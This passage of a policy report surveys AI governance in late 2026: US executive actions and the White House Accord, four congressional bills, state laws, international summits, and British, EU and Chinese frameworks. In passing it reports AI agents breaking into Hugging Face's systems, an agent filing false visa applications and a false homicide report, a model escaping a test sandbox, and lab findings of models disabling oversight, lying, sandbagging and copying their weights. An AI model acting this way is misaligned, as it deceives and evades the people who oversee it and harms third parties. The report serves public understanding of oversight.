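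President Joe Biden acted sooner. In May 2023 he met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. By July the leading companies had promised to test their models before releasing them. Biden's executive order of October 2023 legally required anyone training a model above a very high threshold of computing power to tell the government and hand over the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, but gave nobody the power to block a model. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* now lists it as defunct, because Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

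Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about building data centres faster, cutting regulation and exporting American AI. It also kept an existing Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump issued an executive order that month telling agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered "onerous" and to look at withholding grants from those states. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That requires preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, and Congress had not passed such a law.

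Congress did pass its annual defence act that month. One provision requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's tasks include forecasting how AGI might arrive and what it would mean for the armed forces, and a report is due at the end of January 2027. Few federal laws require officials to plan for AGI, and this one applies only to military officials.

### Testing without a statute

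The administration changed course in 2026, when models became able to carry out serious cyberattacks. It put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the beginning of July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, so they can badly harm a company that sells worldwide.

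On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Most of the provisions listed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) concern securing computer systems and protecting American technology from theft. The order also created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Officials worked out the rules with the companies over the summer. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a White House meeting on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, as well as unhappiness among smaller developers.

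The government finalised the rules that month but had still not released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) gives the main terms: companies may submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, and the threshold for which models qualify is classified. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the scheme covers and whether companies may also share them with foreign governments.

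Conner called the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. How accurate that is matters because no statute gives the president a general power to license AI models. In July CNBC reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations got early access to the newest models (republished in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

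Both accounts can be accurate, because a company may be legally free to refuse a request and still judge refusal too risky. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials can punish a company without publishing reasons or meeting any legal test, and that a future administration could use the same methods on a company whose chatbot it found "too woke".

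This scheme has brought the federal government closer to being able to oversee AI than any measure it has announced publicly. Officials see some models early and have influenced who may use them. But the scheme began quietly, out of concern about hacking, and the administration could end it without any public announcement.

### The Accord of 29 September

Trump rejected the warnings about loss of control. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also wondered why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he blamed "negative forces" for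 raising such concerns.

On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. Later that day, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

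The Accord is one page long. It commits the companies to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't.
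3. An independent outside auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Trump called these promises "morally binding", but they have no legal force. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* quotes the document's only provision for changing that, which says the parties may later "codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that never hires an auditor would break its promise, but the Accord sets no penalty and does not define what counts as a failure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might conceivably treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but that would be a new use of existing law.

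Trump said afterwards, "They're going to police themselves." Musk described the Accord as companies grading each other's homework, which he thought better than each grading its own, but its wording is closer to a company hiring its own examiner. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the industry accepting responsibility.

None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become, how fast a company may develop it, or how much of the research AI may do. Even the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards may create legal trouble, since plaintiffs have already sued the companies under competition law for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The controls would be worth having even if AI improved no further, because AI agents are already breaking into other people's computers. An auditor with good access would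 also be useful if AI surpassed its makers, so the Accord is a commitment that bears on superhuman AI, though it is unenforceable.

That day Trump also signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He explained that the technology is "not artificial". The order gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition. In the meantime, the new term officially covers even the chatbot on America.gov, a website for federal services that Trump had presented that morning. The phrase's use in a new federal document therefore doesn't show that officials are thinking about machines that outperform people.

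### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and its other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force had 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be.

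The group's stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The article also reports that the group will look for ways to respond to AI incidents under existing authorities, which means it has no new powers. Its members can use their agencies' existing powers, and the FTC is reportedly already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

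Clayton has sounded stricter than the president. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. By then Anthropic had told the authorities about another set of incidents. During tests between May and August, its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and Claude had also sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a homicide. The SI Force responded that notifying victims and repairing the damage was "not optional". RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points out that the SI Force's statement named no penalty for companies that report late or not at all.

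On 3 December members of the SI Force met the six signatories and set deadlines under the Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will monitor whether its models behave as intended and stay out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have held a board committee review by then.

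The dates make the Accord easier to check. In January, reporters and members of Congress can ask each of the six who its auditor is. Finding out what the auditor saw will be harder, because an auditor under contract normally sees only what the client agrees to show.

### Four bills

Members of Congress have proposed what the Accord leaves out, a public official with legal power to stop a model. Four bills matter most.

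The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, is the most drastic bill. Its pause on advanced AI would begin as soon as the bill became law and last until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety standards and a process for reviewing models. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Individuals who violated the act could go to prison for up to twenty years, and courts could dissolve companies that did, according to AI Central's *A Look At The Facts*.

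The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. According to a summary of the bill, it includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, which most people would call AGI. Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Claude already speeds up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July, so the permanent ban might cover existing models, depending on how many criteria a system must meet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is also worried about safety, opposed the ban as too broad and preferred a regulated pause under an independent authority.

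Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as a bipartisan compromise with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and others. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would include risk plans, audits and incident reports, and would grow with the developer's size. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to carry out the assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

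The original bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that overrides only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the new version would also make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, so they may have strengthened the bill but lost its main Republican sponsor.

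The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The three released an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December, in an announcement that Targeted News Service carried, but have not formally introduced the bill. Jacobs promised civil penalties, emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.

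In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge SAFE the strongest of the three bills that would regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence. The bill would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

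SAFE would let CAISI require companies to keep a set level of human oversight and to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. For example, CAISI might cap the computing power that AI systems could use for research without a person's approval. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But it would not have to do so, and an administration that opposed slowing AI development could leave the power unused.

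SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028. Anthropic's June figures show how much its models can improve in less time. Some delay is hard to avoid, since CAISI would have to write standards and hire people able to apply them, but Congress could shorten it by paying for that work before the rules take effect.

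Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the fourth bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. Companies would need a government licence to release an advanced model, and independent organisations, not officials, would do the testing. FRONTIER allows a company to go ahead unless the secretary finds a reason to stop it. Because MONITOR requires approval first, an overworked regulator would delay releases instead of letting them through. Schiff is among the few senators to write openly about the prospect of AI that surpasses human abilities. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he described the country as heading "towards AGI and the unknown" and doubted that all his colleagues had been studying the danger.

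| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | New federal agency | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations |
| Who could block one | The new agency, and the ban itself | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Commerce secretary | Commerce Department, by withholding a licence |
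| Recursive self-improvement | Ability to speed up AI research is part of the definition of what is banned | Disclosure and audits | CAISI may limit it | No direct limit |
| Stronger state laws | No preemption clause in published summaries | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Hashim and colleagues give no starting dates for FRONTIER or MONITOR. They call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. That description is fair if one excludes the Sanders-Casar ban and does not count audits as dealing with self-improvement.

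Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusal. But it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

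Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Requiring a judge's approval would guard against the political misuse that the Cato Institute fears. But officials would need to show in advance what a model was about to do, which Anthropic's own evaluators find difficult. The draft would also override some state laws.

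### The Congress that meets in January

The midterm elections gave the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Trump stays in office until January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need eleven in the Senate and about thirty in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that one strong enough to be useful would have great difficulty surviving a veto. He suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass.

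Some of this has Republican support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But in its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI, none of which requires a bill to address loss of control.

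Lawmakers had not agreed on a plan by early December. They were divided over whether federal rules should preempt state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and proposals ranged from transparency rules to Sanders's ban. Sanders told the Senate that week that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control.

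Lawmakers also had not decided which committee should handle the subject. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, a 269-page package published in June, would have had to go to as many as eight House committees. The two split it into eleven bills, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

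A single committee could deal with the subject as a whole. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee, a special panel for one issue. Incoming chairs of existing committees then lobbied against it to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer, who has not taken a position.

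Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee again, has released her own framework for governing frontier AI. It explicitly covers loss of control and proposes a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Beyer, Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides lead it, and more than two dozen members had joined by the end of the month. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out why and to inform Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so its influence will depend on its members' seats on committees that can.

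### What the states have enacted

State legislatures have passed the binding laws that Congress has not. Tam's *United States*, a guide for businesses, lists the main ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

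In September 2026 California also became the first state to regulate who may audit AI. Two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a compulsory register of auditors and a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest in the result. The laws do not require companies to be audited, but an audit can reduce a company's liability. Compulsory registration was due to start in 2029. After the calls for a slowdown, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider both placing auditors inside frontier companies and a kill switch that the state could verify.

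California's transparency law requires companies to disclose their plans but does not give the state a general power to stop a model. Its incident reports could provide some of the records officials would need to notice recursive self-improvement.

The federal government has discouraged other states from following. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers, was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with almost 70% of the vote, and he could try again in 2027.

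### What was in force

The second column gives the furthest of the four steps, from noticing to capacity, that each measure has reached.

| Measure | Furthest step | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Deliberation, which the law requires | Yes |
| Federal testing before release | Some capacity | Yes, but voluntary and unpublished |
| White House Accord | Commitment without legal force | Yes, with auditors due by 31 December |
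| SI Force | Deliberation | Yes, with a report due about 1 February |
| The four federal bills | Deliberation | No |
| House caucus | Deliberation | Formed, but with no powers |
| California's transparency law | Commitment, with some capacity through incident reports | Yes |
| California's auditor laws | Commitment | Signed, but compulsory registration has not begun |
| New York's RAISE Act | Commitment | No, from January 2027 |
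| Audits in Illinois | Commitment | No, from 2028 |

In the first week of December, no federal statute specifically authorized officials to stop a company from letting an AI system train its own successor without supervision, even if CAISI's testers had discovered the plan beforehand. Officials could have asked the company to wait or threatened export controls. Those controls can keep a finished model from foreign customers, but they are poorly suited to stopping a training run inside the United States.

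## The international summits, Britain, the European Union and China

Nearly all the companies that build frontier AI are American or Chinese. Other governments can seek common rules with the United States and China, test models with the companies' consent, or set conditions for selling AI in their own markets. They have tried all three since 2023 and have had the least success with common rules.

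### Four summits

In November 2023 the British government hosted 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the Second World War. The United States and China both signed the resulting statement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Ministers later told the UK Parliament that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. The signatories promised to share research and meet again, but made no commitment to act if a model proved dangerous.

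The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 said that severe risks included a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They committed to working out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the statement. China attended but did not sign.

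Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a separate promise in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it had chosen itself. No summit has come closer to a commitment to stop, though the promise was voluntary.

France devoted most of its AI Action Summit in February 2025 to investment, jobs, energy use and wider access. The thresholds promised in Seoul did not appear. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security.

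A year later, the United States rejoined the signatories for a declaration that asked even less of them. The text adopted in New Delhi, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces in full, does not contain the word "risk". Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and notes that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The declaration initially had 88 endorsements, and three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

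| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it contains on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Models that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, without the United States and Britain | General references to safety |
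| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Nothing |

The change of government in Washington explains part of this, but the mix of participants had changed too. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI. Governments there have good reason to care more about affordable computing power than about the alignment of models being built elsewhere. Many participants in New Delhi hoped to stop the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. That aim is serious and would become more urgent if superhuman AI arrived, but a summit that needs 91 endorsements is poorly suited to negotiating limits on perhaps a dozen companies.

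Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027, the first since the Hugging Face breach.

### What the scientists reported

The Bletchley summit also started a scientific review, which has kept to the original subject. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of countries on the panel includes China but not the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to lend their names to it.

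In their account, three conditions would have to come together before people lost control of an AI system:

1. An AI system is able to undermine control, for instance by hiding what it does, working alone for long periods and surviving attempts to shut it down.
2. It tends to use those abilities, either because somebody told it to or because training gave it goals that nobody intended.
3. People have put it somewhere it can do harm, with access to cloud computing, say, or permission to run code.

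Laboratory studies had already found parts of the first two. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models did worse on tests of dangerous abilities after being given information that a high score would restrict their release. In at least one study, a model copied what was presented as its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new server. But models still failed at necessary steps such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks.

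Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. By then, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could handle had been doubling every seven months. Five months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents were moving around inside Hugging Face's systems. This breach happened at a real company, while most of the report's examples came from simulations. It falls short of loss of control, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI could not stop its agents. The team had expected a yearly report to date quickly, so it published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

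Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to determine how dangerous a model must be before governments should require safeguards, and publishing the report more often would not fill this gap. The ministers in Seoul had promised to answer a similar question by February 2025.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss the panel's findings. The panel is not allowed to deal with military AI, and its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against them.

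Nearly every country belongs to the UN, so the panel can reach governments that no summit host would invite. It is less clear how much attention the panel will give to superhuman AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to the dangers of frontier AI partly to complement the panel's broader work. If this division of labour holds, the panel will spend much of its time on other subjects.

### Britain: testing by consent

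The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and took its present name in February 2025, when ministers gave more weight to crime and national security. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Testing a model costs far less, but few governments have anything like the institute's expertise.

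Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute examine whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and whether the models could escape control. In one set of tests, they separately measured the steps involved in self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. Two models from Anthropic and OpenAI did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps. By testing each step, officials can see which obstacles remain before a model can replicate itself. In July 2025 the institute also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research by outside scientists.

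The leading American companies have voluntarily given the institute access to models before release. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a launch or make a company fix the problems its testers find. Companies that cooperate get expert testing and some goodwill. But cooperating would benefit a company least in the most important case, when it is in a close race and suspects that the test results will be bad.

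If anyone can download a model's weights, the institute can test the model without asking, but nobody can recall it. Such models can also be hard to contain. In August, Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K3 got around one of the institute's sandboxes, the isolated environments in which evaluators run tests. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) attributes the finding to the American company Frontier Security and reports that the model exploited a loophole during a cybersecurity test.

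A law could make access mandatory. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised one with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In 2025 ministers began discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and postponed it. By the end of that year they had published neither a draft nor a formal consultation.

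Britain's National Risk Register describes the emergencies for which the country prepares, from pandemics to the failure of the electricity grid. In 2023 the government classed AI as a "chronic" risk, one that does harm gradually, and gave it no emergency scenario. The 2025 edition has no scenario for losing control of AI either. Adding one would require a department to take responsibility for the risk and estimate the potential damage. Somebody would then have to find out, for example, who may order a data centre to be disconnected and how long that would take.

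For the Bletchley summit, the British government's science office published five scenarios for 2030, one of which involved a system close to AGI. Britain has taken the four steps from noticing to capacity in an unusual order, since it has built real capacity to find dangerous models but has not yet committed to doing anything when it finds one.

### The European Union: a duty with fines attached

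European law imposes strong obligations but has relatively few staff behind it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act mentions problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models, only in its preamble.

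A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, makes the duty specific. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's list of possible causes of loss of control includes deception, power-seeking and the autonomous improvement of AI.

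A company that signs the code has to do the following:

- write down in advance which levels of risk it would accept, and what it will do as a model approaches them
- go on developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally with the findings of outside evaluators
- report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company

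OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets its duties under the AI Act in some other way.

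The duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them a year later, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. The Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

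Much of the news about the Act has been about delays to a different part of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date would be August 2028. The proposal left the duties on frontier models in place. It shows that the Commission was giving way to complaints about cost and red tape, but it is poor evidence that the EU is retreating on loss of control.

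There are better reasons to doubt the Act's reach. Each company decides which risks are acceptable, so the Commission can more easily punish it for ignoring its own framework than for writing a lax one. The five-day deadline for reporting a breach starts only when the company becomes aware of it, and OpenAI took six days to notice the July incident. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, who worked on research funding, industrial policy and regulation as well as safety.

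The largest gap in the EU's AI Act concerns models that are never sold, because the Act applies to models on the European market. Signatories to its code of practice must also assess risks during development, which helps with models that will later be sold in Europe. But a company that kept its best model in-house to do AI research could argue that the Act did not apply, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin with such a model. The SAFE bill in the US Congress would cover these models by requiring tests before internal use.

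### China: three frameworks

China has its own frontier companies, so its government could act on them directly. Chinese officials have been writing about the risk of losing control of AI for several years. A national standards committee, TC260, published its first AI safety framework in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A second version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second version as a sign that the government's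 expert advisers were growing more concerned.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), no longer treats the danger as only hypothetical. It says that AI has already begun to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed their ability to predict and control it. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The last description fits the Hugging Face breach.

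The principles also call for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. But the same page makes promoting innovation the first priority, and a later passage lists foreign export controls among the security risks. The principles do not suggest that developers should slow down.

TC260 released the document on 14 September, two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. That day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed "fearmongering", and China Daily called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But the next day Guo said countries should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

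These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. In July, President Xi Jinping likewise told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

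Other senior officials rank the dangers differently. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that put threats to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first, and cyberattacks second. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest Chinese statement came on 16 November, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026) begins with the familiar dangers of faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that select targets themselves. It then describes a danger it calls "more alarming". It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence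 explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that some in China read the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. But the editors seem to have meant it, since the shorter web version they ran eleven days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), kept the passage about human survival word for word.

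The proposed remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. A companion extract, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for red lines, early-warning systems and better technical tools to keep AI under human control. It recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This may be diplomatically realistic, but it postpones cooperation on the danger the essay calls most alarming, and another passage criticizes the years it often takes to agree on a single global standard.

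### What binds Chinese developers

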